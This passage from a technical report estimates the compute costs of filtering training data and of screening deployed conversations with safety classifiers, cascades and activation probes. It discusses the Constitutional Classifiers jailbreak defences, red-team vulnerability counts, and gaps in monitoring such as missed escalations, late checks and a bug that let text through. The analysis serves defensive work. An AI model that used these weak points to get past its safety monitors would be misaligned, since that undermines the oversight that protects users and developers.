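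Two studies from 2026 show how much the compute saved by selection depends on the job. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph*, scoring took 192 H100-hours, while training the 1.2-billion-parameter main model would take about 150 at 40% utilisation. A single run would need a multiplier of about 2.3 to break even. By contrast, *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* reports a clear saving with selection included. The researchers adapted a 1.1-billion-parameter model to new material with 1 billion selected tokens, using 69.3 GPU-hours in all. The model adapted better than it did with 10 billion unselected tokens, which took 3.9 times as many GPU-hours. If training time scales with tokens, selection took about 60% of the 69.3 hours, but it saved far more training time than that.

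### Multipliers change with scale

A multiplier measured on small models may not hold for a large one. In the BETR experiments, larger training runs did best with looser filters, so a cutoff that suits a small run can be too strict for a large one. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) goes further, with a method that searches for which documents, and how many, give the best result after a fixed amount of training. With this method, the training budget affects which data are worth selecting, as well as whether there is enough compute to select them.

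When good data run out, the multiplier can fall below 1. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a pool of 670 million web tokens and on five filtered versions of it, with as many passes over the data as helped. The unfiltered pool gave the worst results with little compute, but it eventually gave the best results for models with 330 million parameters or more. They measured prediction error on three text collections, and the effect depends on repeating scarce data many times. The BETR study assumes an unlimited supply of data and found a fairly steady advantage from filtering up to 10^22 FLOPs. A developer with plenty of unused text is closer to the BETR case, while one that has already repeated its filtered corpus several times should expect less from a stricter grader.

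Measuring the multiplier properly also takes substantial compute. BETR trained 53 models for each dataset, which takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs by the 6ND rule. That is only 0.2% of the compute for the 100-billion-parameter main model, but nearly half the compute to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens.

### Why safety filtering needs a separate account

A filter that removes dangerous text isn't meant to make the main model learn faster. At best, its multiplier on ordinary tasks is 1, and the break-even condition then requires a labelling cost below zero. If the filter also removes useful text, the multiplier falls slightly below 1 and the developer pays twice:

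cost of safety filtering = r + (1/m − 1)

Labelling in *Deep Ignorance* took 0.83% of training compute. With a hypothetical multiplier of 0.99, the total overhead would be 1.8%. No saving in training would offset this, so the developer has to decide whether the reduction in dangerous ability justifies the extra compute.

Rathi and Radford measure that reduction with a compute multiplier relative to an unfiltered model. The multiplier should be as far below 1 as possible on the unwanted subject and stay near 1 on others. The filtered models also improved more slowly on the unwanted subject as compute grew, so measuring a small model may understate the effect on a large one.

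If a developer adds the two kinds of filtering together, the savings from quality selection can hide a safety filter that uses too much compute. A good safety filter can also look wasteful, because removing it would raise the combined multiplier. The Ask-LLM prompt mixes the two by telling the grader to look for informative text and reject harmful content in a single score, so its multiplier doesn't measure how much harmful text it removed. A grader can judge both in one pass, but it should return separate scores. The developer then needs to count only the extra compute for the second score and the value of the text that the safety threshold removes against the safety filter.

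## Can the cost of labelling be spread over several training runs?

The break-even condition in the last section assigns all the labelling compute to one training run. A developer who trains several models on the same labelled text can spread much of that compute across them, so a grader that takes too much compute for one run may still be worth using.

### The cost per run

Labelling involves three costs. Building the grader (B) covers labelling a sample, training a classifier and testing it, and the developer pays it again only when replacing the grader. Running the grader once over the existing corpus costs L, which is 2nR for a grader that only reads. Each later run then needs labels for whatever share u of the corpus is new or needs relabelling. For k runs of equal size on a corpus that stays the same size,

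labelling cost per run = (B + L + (k − 1) × u × L) / k

Take the 100-billion-parameter main model again, with a 70-billion-parameter grader reading the 26 trillion tokens left after cheap rules. One pass takes 30% of the training compute. If building the grader takes another 1%, the cost per run as a share of training compute is:

| Share new or relabelled each time (u) | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
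|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.3% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 31.3% | 8.7% | 4.4% |
| 30% | 31.3% | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 31.3% | 30.5% | 30.4% |

With 20 runs and 10% new text each time, labelling breaks even at a compute multiplier of only 1.05, compared with 1.46 for a single run. Running the same grader over the 200-trillion-token raw pool takes 233% of the training compute, which no multiplier could make up for in one run. Spread over 20 runs, it takes about 34% per run, and a multiplier of 1.5 would be enough.

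As k grows, the cost per run approaches uL, so each additional run lowers it by less. If a tenth of the corpus is new each time, the updates will together have cost as much as the first full pass by the eleventh run. For web text, u can be fairly small. FineWeb-Edu's grader scored 96 crawls, so if crawls are similar in size, adding ten more would make about a tenth of the corpus new.

Dividing labelling compute by the number of training runs can exaggerate the saving, because most runs are smaller than the largest one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models trained on one dataset. The larger took 2.1 million H100-hours and the smaller almost ten times fewer. Sharing labels between them would make labelling compute, as a share of total training compute, only about 9% lower than if the larger model alone used the labels. Dividing by two runs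 would suggest it was halved. When runs differ in size, it is better to divide total labelling compute by total training compute.

### What makes a label reusable

A quality score describes a document, so the developer can reuse it after changing the main model. Idahl and colleagues store each set of labels under the document's identifier in the source corpus. Anyone who has the corpus can attach the labels without downloading the text again, and can analyse them on modest hardware.

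Storing scores is more useful than storing only keep-or-discard decisions, because the developer can change the threshold without running the grader again. When making FinePDFs, Hugging Face tried two thresholds on the scores of a classifier trained to recognise instructions and answers. A cutoff of 3.5 out of 5 removed 87.7% of documents and worked as a strict quality filter, while a cutoff of 1 removed 13.8% and worked as a spam filter. Someone who has only the filtered corpus can apply a stricter threshold if the scores come with it, but they can't apply a looser one because they don't have the discarded documents.

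Labelling several properties in one reading also makes the labels more likely to suit a later project. *Essential-Web v1.0* tests this by building a mathematics dataset from its stored subject labels. An earlier project, FineMath, had run a 118-million-parameter classifier over 7.1 billion documents to find good mathematics pages. *Essential-Web v1.0* ran the same classifier on only the 116 million documents already labelled as mathematics, about one sixtieth as many. A model further trained on the resulting dataset scored 22.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 26.4% for FineMath and 4.8% for a general web corpus. The gap with FineMath may not be due to the labels, since FineMath also used a text extractor designed for mathematics.

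The original labelling still takes compute, even if the labels are reused. If the FineMath classifier read every document in full, at 1,000 tokens each, its pass took about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOPs. Labelling Essential-Web took about 15 times as many, so its labels would have to replace about 15 passes like FineMath's to save compute. The Essential-Web paper reports four datasets made from its labels, for mathematics, code, medicine and science.

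Stored embeddings let a developer add new labels later, but they take up much more space than the labels. Twelve one-byte labels for each of Essential-Web's 23.6 billion documents would fill about 280 gigabytes, while embeddings of 768 two-byte numbers would fill 36 terabytes.

### Who has reused labels and graders

Several groups have trained models on corpora that others had filtered. *Essential-Web v1.0* trained a 2.3-billion-parameter base model on 320 billion tokens from DataComp-LM's filtered corpus, which also supplied half the training data for a second model. *Deep Ignorance* trained its models on 500 billion tokens from a deduplicated version of that corpus. Hugging Face combined the DataComp-LM corpus with FineWeb-Edu in the training data for SmolLM3. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on FineWeb-Edu to test a new method of data selection.

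DataComp-LM's users saved little grading compute, because fastText takes so little. They mainly avoided the search for a good filter, for which Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments. FineWeb-Edu's users also avoided a more compute-intensive grading pass.

*Deep Ignorance* also shows the limits of reuse. Its researchers could rely on quality filtering that had already been done, but quality scores don't identify documents that would help someone make a biological weapon, so they had to build and run their own safety filter.

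Developers can also reuse a grader on new text. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers on the training data for gpt-oss. This spread the work of building the filters over both training runs, but probably only part of the compute needed to run them. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o's pretraining data ran to October 2023, while the knowledge of the gpt-oss models runs to June 2024. OpenAI would have had to run the filters for the first time on at least the text from the months in between.

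### What forces a developer to label again

A change of policy, such as adding a family of toxins to the list of dangerous subjects, can make every stored safety label out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the written version, so the developer must collect new examples and retrain it. The developer must then run the new classifier over any stored corpus. Relabelling protects only future models, since existing ones have already been trained on the old selection.

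OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as part of their input and reason about it before giving a verdict. A new policy therefore requires no retraining, but each document takes more compute to label. The smaller model is based on one with 3.6 billion active parameters, nine times as many as the 400-million-parameter classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, which took 1.8 × 10^20 FLOPs to prepare. Even if it generated no output, the safeguard model would use more than that in extra compute after processing about 28 billion tokens. For a corpus of trillions of tokens, retraining the small classifier takes far less compute than switching to the safeguard model.

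A grader that takes the policy as input makes more sense when there is little text to check or no time to retrain. OpenAI uses such a grader internally, called Safety Reasoner, to update policies for deployed models. OpenAI often begins a launch with strict policies and a lot of grading compute, then adjusts both as it learns about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than this kind of grader.

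Stored subject labels could reduce the compute needed for relabelling. If a new rule concerns only toxicology, a developer could run the new grader only on documents already labelled as biology, chemistry or medicine. But Essential-Web's subject labels missed about 2% of known mathematics pages. That miss rate hardly matters when collecting mathematics, but it might matter when removing instructions for a weapon.

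Developers have published little about relabelling corpora after policy changes, but cases of relabelling with a different grader are easier to find. Messmer and colleagues scored FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus, with their own quality classifiers. Idahl and colleagues later labelled 1.6 billion of its documents for 18 properties, and the *DAiSy* experiments selected examples from the corpus using quality scores from another classifier. Idahl and colleagues also labelled 156 million documents that Nemotron-CC's classifiers had already rated as high quality. In a smaller sample, they found that this top tier still contained heavy marketing and pages with little information. They had not yet tested whether filtering with the new labels produces a better main model, so it is unclear whether the relabelling was worth the compute.

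New text needs labels even if the grader stays the same. When Hugging Face labelled PDFs, it could reuse the prompt from FineWeb-Edu but not the scores. It trained new classifiers for the PDFs, although DataComp-LM's existing fastText classifier did nearly as well as the new one trained to find similar text. A developer with a new source of text should probably test an existing grader before building another.

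Changing a document's text can also make its label invalid. FineMath first used a classifier to find mathematics pages, then extracted the text of billions of pages again in a way that preserved formulas, and finally classified the new text with a stronger model. Pages rewritten by a language model also need new labels, but grading them takes a small part of the total compute. If a 10-billion-parameter model writes the new version, a 1-billion-parameter model can grade it with less than a tenth of the FLOPs used to write it.

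### When the main model grows

Labels may also suit one size of main model better than another, though researchers disagree about how much. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* and *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) favour looser filters for larger training runs. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) tested several model sizes and training lengths and found no clear trend once it accounted for noise. It suggests that the first paper reached a different conclusion because it relied on extrapolation.

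A developer who has kept the whole pool and its scores can change the threshold with almost no compute, so the disagreement matters mainly to developers who downloaded only the top tenth. The first paper also found that the best threshold loosened much more gradually when only the number of training tokens grew than when model size and training tokens grew together.

If the ranking of filters changes with scale, a new threshold would not be enough. Li and colleagues compared ten datasets and found a correlation of 0.92 between the datasets' scores with 1.4-billion-parameter models and with 6.9-billion-parameter models. This supports reusing labels across that range. It is weaker evidence for much larger models, for which Mohri and colleagues predict that using no filter may eventually work best.

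### Labels that only one run can use

Some methods score documents by how much they would help the main model at its current stage of training. Wang and colleagues call this dynamic selection, as opposed to static selection, which scores the corpus once before training. At each step, OPUS estimates how an update on each candidate document would change the main model's error on a set of good examples. The estimate depends on the model's current weights and on the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The scores therefore have to be recomputed for another model, or for the same model a week later. MATES recomputes its scores less often, but they also depend on the main model. For these methods, u in the formula is 100%, and labelling for 20 runs takes 20 times as much compute as labelling for one.

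The amount of recurring compute is disputed. Wang and colleagues report 4.7% extra compute for OPUS. In the *DAiSy* experiments, on a 124-million-parameter model, OPUS made each training step 4.4 times as long when it selected fixed-length chunks and 7.3 times as long when it selected whole documents. Differences in model size, settings and implementation may explain part of the gap, and the *DAiSy* figures come from researchers testing a competing method.

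DAiSy can reuse part of the work. Its document embeddings can serve any number of training runs, but the small linear scorer applied to them has to be retrained from scratch for each new model, because it learns from the documents the main model is training on.

Labels can go out of date within a single run. In one experiment, the researchers limited the main model to 10 billion distinct tokens, so it had to repeat documents. A scorer that gave old labels nearly full weight kept selecting the same narrow set of documents, and the model overfitted. The best scorer reduced the weight of old labels by 10% at each labelling step. With labels collected every four training steps, the default setting, most of its information came from roughly the previous 40 steps, in a run of 256,000.

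Whether scores are worth updating depends on the data. *DAiSy* also tested a fixed score, the similarity between a document's embedding and the average embedding of the target examples. For English text with plenty of data, the fixed score achieved 82% to 92% of DAiSy's reduction in error on the target tasks, depending on the model size and how selective the filter was. A developer training many models might reasonably accept the smaller reduction in exchange for a score that never needs updating. On a mixture of six languages, however, the fixed score gave no benefit on the target tasks, perhaps partly because the embeddings were weaker. In one setting, almost half the text it selected was Portuguese.

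### Deployment brings new text every day

When a grader checks conversations instead of a stored corpus, almost nothing can be reused except the grader. Each new conversation needs its own verdict, even if the same user has asked about the same subject before. Each rollout that a main model produces during reinforcement learning also needs its own.

Suppose a developer uses 1.8 × 10^20 FLOPs to build a 400-million-parameter classifier, as in *Deep Ignorance*, and runs it on a trillion tokens of conversation a month. Running it takes 8 × 10^20 FLOPs a month, so building it accounts for 18% of the total compute after one month but less than 2% after a year. Sharing the compute for building it with a training project would therefore save very little. If traffic doubles, the compute needed to run the classifier each month doubles too.

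However, a policy change is easier to handle in deployment. The developer has to update the grader but only needs to run it on new conversations, unless the developer also wants to search old ones for misuse. The same change may require another pass over trillions of tokens in a training corpus.

This difference matters most for small developers. Scoring the kept corpus can take more compute than training a small main model. With public labels, the developer can skip the scoring and choose documents by querying the labels.

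Public labels help less with safety. Idahl and colleagues include labels for harmful content and personal information, but warn that these can't replace a dedicated moderation system. They also note that someone could use safety labels to find harmful documents instead of removing them. A detailed public list of pages about dangerous pathogens would carry that risk, so a small developer may have to do this part of the filtering alone.

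Once a grader has been released, a small developer can download it instead of building one. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are free to use and modify, and work with a policy the developer writes. But the developer still needs compute for every conversation the models label. OpenAI describes them as too demanding to run easily on all of a platform's content, and uses smaller classifiers to choose what its own Safety Reasoner checks.

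## What does it cost to screen every conversation with a separate classifier?

The classifier must run on every new conversation, so whether a developer can screen them all depends on how much compute it adds to each one.

### The overhead formula

With n as the classifier's active parameters and N as the main model's, the overhead also depends on how many tokens each model processes:

overhead = (n / N) × (tokens the classifier processes / tokens the main model processes)

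If both models process each token once, a 1-billion-parameter classifier adds 1% to the compute needed to run a 100-billion-parameter main model.

The classifier can easily process more tokens than the main model, for example if it processes its instructions again with every exchange. Its share of GPU time may be lower than its share of FLOPs, because the main model spends much of its time generating text. It may also be higher, if the classifier is small and leaves much of the GPU's capacity unused.

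The formula assumes that the classifier is on for all traffic, which isn't always true. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon classifiers were off.

### Rereading a growing conversation

The meaning of a message often depends on what came before it, so a classifier usually needs the earlier turns as well as the latest one. Suppose a conversation has k turns of equal length and the classifier rereads all of it after each turn. It reads one turn, then two, then three, and so on up to k. The total is

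1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1) / 2 turn-readings

A classifier that keeps its KV cache processes only the new turn each time, so it processes k turns in a k-turn conversation. Without the cache, it processes (k + 1) / 2 times as much text. The table shows the effect for a 2-billion-parameter classifier and a 100-billion-parameter main model that keeps its cache.

| Turns | Turn-readings with a cache | Turn-readings without | Overhead with a cache | Overhead without |
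|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 2% | 6% |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 2% | 21% |
| 50 | 50 | 1,275 | 2% | 51% |

If the main model also reread everything at each turn, the overhead would return to 2%, but of a much larger total.

The classifier's cache takes up memory while the user thinks about the next message, unless the operator moves it to cheaper storage and loads it back. A developer who can't keep the cache could show the classifier only the last three turns after each new one. Over a 20-turn conversation, the classifier would then read 57 turns in total instead of 210, but it may miss what an early message revealed about the user's purpose. Checking the whole conversation after every fourth turn would mean reading 60 turns, but some problems would be found three turns late. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes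 a different approach, in which the main model assesses the conversation from its own cache, so no second model has to read it.

### Checking a reply while the main model writes it

A classifier can check a finished reply in one pass, but the user then either has to wait for the whole reply or sees it before the check is done. Most chat services show the text as the model writes it, so a classifier meant to block harmful replies has to check the reply repeatedly while it is still incomplete.

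If the classifier caches its computation on earlier tokens, scoring a reply repeatedly as it is generated takes no more FLOPs than a single check at the end. Suppose the input has 2,000 tokens, the reply has 600, and the classifier gives a score after every 50 tokens of the reply. With a cache, it processes 2,600 tokens in total, the same as for a single check. Without a cache, it would reread the input and the reply so far at each of the 12 checks, for a total of 27,900 tokens, almost 11 times as many.

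Frequent checks can waste GPU time. Each check adds only 50 tokens per conversation, so the GPU does little arithmetic each time it loads the classifier's weights, unless the operator batches many conversations together. Checking less often uses the GPU more efficiently, but more text reaches the user before the classifier can stop the reply.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a classifier stops replies soon enough. The system, built at Anthropic, defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. After each token, the output classifier estimates whether the finished reply will be harmful, and the system ends the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts. The researchers then took the replies that only the output classifier had caught and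 cut each one at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. The remaining text was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

Stopping a reply also depends on the software around the classifier. In an earlier trial of the system, a bug let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

### Cascades

Most conversations are plainly harmless, and a small classifier can recognise many of them. In a cascade, a cheap first-stage classifier reads everything and escalates suspicious exchanges to a more expensive second stage. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on all traffic, and e is the share escalated,

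cost of the cascade = c₁ + e × c₂

Suppose the 100-billion-parameter main model is screened by a first-stage classifier with 1 billion parameters and a second-stage classifier with 10 billion. Running the second stage on everything would add 10% to the main model's compute. If the first stage sends only 5% of traffic to the second, the two stages together add 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.5%.

| Share escalated | Overhead of the cascade |
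|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 10% |

The cascade saves compute as long as e is below 1 − c₁/c₂, which is 90% here. The formula assumes escalated exchanges are of average length. If the first stage tends to flag long ones, e should be the share of tokens escalated.

Because harmful conversations are rare, nearly everything the first stage escalates is a false alarm. A single classifier that refused 5% of conversations would be useless. In a cascade, users don't notice an escalation that the second stage clears, so the developer can set a low threshold for the first stage. The system refuses a conversation or sends it to a human reviewer only if the second stage flags it. Human review is far more expensive than either classifier.

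The second stage of a cascade checks only the conversations that the first stage escalates, so it can't catch harmful ones that the first stage missed. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful conversations and the second recognises 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. A better second stage can't raise that figure above 98%.

Another design escalates only the cases the first stage is unsure about. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline whose first classifier runs on ordinary processors. This classifier decides clearly safe and clearly harmful cases itself and escalates any score within a set margin of its threshold. Widening the margin reduces misses but escalates more cases, and the right margin depends on the threshold. For toxic text, the best threshold was 0.15, so a margin of 0.15 escalated every score from 0 to 0.30, which included most of the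 samples. The average delay was 75 milliseconds, compared with 59 milliseconds at a margin of 0.05. On four other tests, the choice between these two margins changed the F1 score by only a few thousandths.

### Anthropic's first generation: 23.7% more compute

Sharma and colleagues built a system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the main model's output. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate training examples from it.

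The first prototype used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as classifiers to guard the same model. This prototype withstood over 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The next version used classifiers trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku on improved data. It blocked over 95% of synthetic jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the main model alone. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

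The 23.7% is an estimate based on API prices. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and priced the tokens that each model would process. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, running the main model on an average exchange costs the same as 22,359 input tokens. The two classifiers together process 19,930 tokens. A 23.7% overhead then implies that processing a token with a classifier cost about 27% as much as processing an input token with the main model.

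So the classifiers were not very small, and 97% of what they processed was input. By the same method, prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do both checks would add about 89%. Having it write out its reasoning first would raise this only to about 100%, because the two checks together produced fewer than 500 tokens of reasoning on average. Reasoning adds much more when the exchanges being graded are short.

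The estimate assumes that the classifiers' instructions are cached efficiently and counts other input at the full rate for both the main model and the classifiers. If the main model reused earlier turns from a cache and the classifiers didn't, the true overhead would be higher.

The rise in refusals is uncertain too. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations is only 19 more refusals, and Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the difference was not statistically significant. Still, a rise of that size would mean 380,000 more refusals a day at a service with 100 million daily conversations.

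Shrinking the classifiers further would have saved compute but weakened the defence. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks at a fixed false positive rate. The next generation of classifiers saved compute mainly by running a capable classifier less often.

### Constitutional Classifiers++: about 1%

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three successors to the original design.

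The first is an exchange classifier, a single model that reads the reply together with the input. It can recognise a reply that looks harmless in isolation but isn't in context. It took about 50% more compute than the team's rebuilt version of the original system, because a Haiku-sized model now read the output as well, instead of a smaller one.

That increase is larger than expected from the 2025 token counts. With 607 output tokens for every 19,323 input tokens, moving the output to the larger classifier should add at most about 3%. A likely explanation is that caching reduced the compute needed for the input, while checking the output in small batches increased it for the output, so the output accounted for a much larger share of the total compute than of the tokens.

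The second successor is a two-stage cascade. Its first-stage classifier is about a third of the size of the second-stage classifier and escalates roughly 10% of traffic. The third successor, the production system, uses a probe as its first stage. The probe takes almost no compute because it reuses the main model's internal activations, and it escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

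Red-teamers, who are paid to try to break a system, tested all four designs. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack method got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
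| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system had the fewest vulnerabilities per attempt, but testers found only one, two and five in the three newer designs, so their order could be chance. The team also changed the rewards and some of the questions between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme completely broke the two-stage cascade, though it took much effort and automated tools. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the large saving in compute didn't visibly weaken the defence.

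The relative compute figures mostly fit the cascade formula. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and escalates 10% of traffic, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second stage on everything. The first stage then accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The cascade's total of 27.8 on the table's scale implies a figure of about 64 for running the second stage on all traffic. The production system's figures also imply about 64, since its 3.5 divided by 5.5% is 63.6.

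A newer model and a more efficient serving pipeline reduced the figure from 150 to 64, a factor of 2.3, though Cunningham and colleagues put this part at a factor of three. The cascade accounts for the other factor of 2.3, and replacing its first stage with a probe reduced the total by a further factor of eight.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production system would add roughly 1% extra compute if it screened Claude Opus 4's traffic. Multiplying the first generation's 23.7% overhead by the relative figure of 3.5% gives 0.83%, which is close to that. The match is partly luck, because the 23.7% is a share of the compute used to run a different main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rebuilt system used a smaller output classifier than the original.

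The percentage of compute that screening adds depends on the main model as much as on the classifier. If screening adds 1% to the compute needed to run one model, the same classifier reading the same share of traffic would add about 5% for a model that needs a fifth as much compute.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, in a "shadow" test that recorded what the system would have refused. The refusal rate was 0.05%, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the rebuilt version of the original system. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the production system. At 100 million conversations a day, a 0.05% rate would mean 50,000 refusals a day.

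### OpenAI's safety reasoning: up to 16% of compute

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it disclosed that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total compute in some launches. That total includes the safety reasoning itself, so the overhead on all other compute was up to 0.16 / 0.84, or 19%. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI put the overhead of some new safety monitoring at a similar 20%.

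The 16% figure is a maximum for launches, not typical of an established product. Safety Reasoner, the internal grader behind the figure, also checks images and videos at several steps while a model generates them, so the figure may not apply to a text-only service.

A grader that reads a policy and writes out its reasoning takes more compute than one that only reads the conversation. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model has 3.6 billion active parameters, so if it read each token once and wrote nothing, it would add 3.6% to the FLOPs of a 100-billion-parameter main model. If it also read a 1,000-token policy with each 1,000-token exchange and wrote 500 tokens of reasoning, it would process 2,500 tokens for every 1,000 that the main model does, and the overhead would rise to 9%. Caching the policy would lower this to 5.4%.

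OpenAI limits the compute by running classifiers in a cascade. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first check whether content is about the subject, and Safety Reasoner reviews only what they select. OpenAI tunes these classifiers for high recall, so they also pass on a lot of harmless content. In the example, a 400-million-parameter classifier that read everything and escalated 5% would cut the overhead from 9% to 0.4% + 0.05 × 9% = 0.85%.

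Filtering by subject in the first stage saves the most compute when the subject is rare. Few conversations on a general chat service concern pathogens, but most might on a service for biologists, and the cascade would save little there. A first stage that looks for signs of misuse, like Anthropic's, can keep the escalated share low on such a service, although misuse is harder to identify than subject.

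OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user gets the reply without waiting for the verdict. OpenAI can still intervene if the review finds a problem. Running the review later lets the operator fill large batches or use chips that would otherwise be idle, though it takes the same number of FLOPs. Asynchronous review suits harms that build up over time better than a single reply that gives away dangerous information.

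The extra compute improves accuracy somewhat, though not on every test. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes an internal test in which a model classifies a text against several policies at once and gets credit only if every label is right. Two other tests use public datasets of labelled text and measure the F1 score.

| Model | All policies right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
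|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before safety training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The larger safeguard model uses about 40% more FLOPs per token than the smaller one, but scores only 2.7 points higher on the internal test and no higher on the public ones. Training for the task raised the 20-billion-parameter model's internal score by 11.5 points without changing the compute per token. A developer with simple policies would therefore have little reason to run the larger model.

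### How long screening takes to match training

The 100-billion-parameter main model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs to train. If it serves a trillion tokens a day at 2 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, it uses 2 × 10^23 FLOPs daily and matches its training compute after 60 days. A classifier that adds 10% to this daily compute would take 600 days to use as much as training did, and one that adds 1% would take 6,000 days, or over 16 years.

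The compute used for screening overtakes the compute used to filter the training data much sooner. The next table compares screening with two labelling jobs for the same main model: running a 400-million-parameter safety classifier over the 20 trillion training tokens, and running a 1-billion-parameter quality grader over the whole raw pool.

| Screening overhead | FLOPs per day | Days to match the safety classifier | Days to match the quality grader | Days to match training |
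|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | 4.7 × 10^22 | 0.3 | 8 | 253 |
| 10% | 2 × 10^22 | 0.8 | 20 | 600 |
| 1% | 2 × 10^21 | 8 | 200 | 6,000 |

Even at 1%, about a week of screening uses as much compute as one pass of the safety classifier over the entire training set. A developer who wants to reduce the total compute used for safety grading will usually save more by cutting the deployed classifier's compute than by cutting the training filter's. The two don't replace each other, however, because a filter on training data still has some effect after someone copies the weights and runs them without the classifier.

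At 40% utilisation and $2.74 per H100-hour, screening with 10% overhead costs about $38,000 a day, or $14 million a year. With 1% overhead, it costs $1.4 million a year. By comparison, training the main model costs about $23 million. A small classifier that reached only 10% utilisation would cost four times as much at either overhead.

Developers rarely keep a main model in service for 16 years. If the developer replaces this one after a year, screening will have used 61% as much compute as training at 10% overhead, and 6% as much at 1%. Screening reaches the training compute sooner if traffic grows. If traffic starts at a trillion tokens a day and doubles every six months, this takes about 310 days at 10% overhead and about 830 days at 1%.

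## How much is saved by reusing the deployed model's own computation?

A separate classifier uses nearly all its compute to read the conversation, which the main model has already read to answer it. While reading, the main model computes activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside each layer. A grader that reuses these activations, or the KV cache, can skip most of the reading. A developer can train a very small classifier on the activations, retrain a copy of the model's last layers as a classifier, or ask the model about the conversation after it has answered.

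### Counting a probe's operations

A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. This is a single dot product. If the main model is d numbers wide and has N active parameters, the probe takes 2d FLOPs per token and the main model takes 2N, so

probe overhead = d / N

If the 100-billion-parameter main model is 10,000 numbers wide, the probe uses 20,000 FLOPs per token and the main model uses 200 billion, so the probe adds one ten-millionth to the compute. Many probes are more elaborate. One that first passes the activations through a layer of 100 units needs about 2 million FLOPs per token, which is still only 0.001% of the main model's compute.

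For a linear probe, fetching the activations from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, because the chip does only one multiplication and one addition for each number it fetches. At two bytes per number, the activations for a trillion tokens a day take up 2 × 10^16 bytes. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the probe would occupy one chip for 1.7 hours a day, at a cost of about $4.50. A separate classifier with 1% overhead would cost about $3,800 a day for the same tokens. If the software applies the probe while the activations are already on the chip, the probe would cost less than $4.50 a day.

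### Probes and retrained layers against dedicated classifiers

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much accuracy is lost by using such a small grader. They trained probes and other classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The test included 2,500 prompts that red-teamers had used to get harmful replies from a Claude model. The team compared each method with dedicated classifiers of four sizes by how many harmful prompts each caught at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

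| Method | Extra FLOPs, as a share of the main model's | Dedicated classifiers with similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
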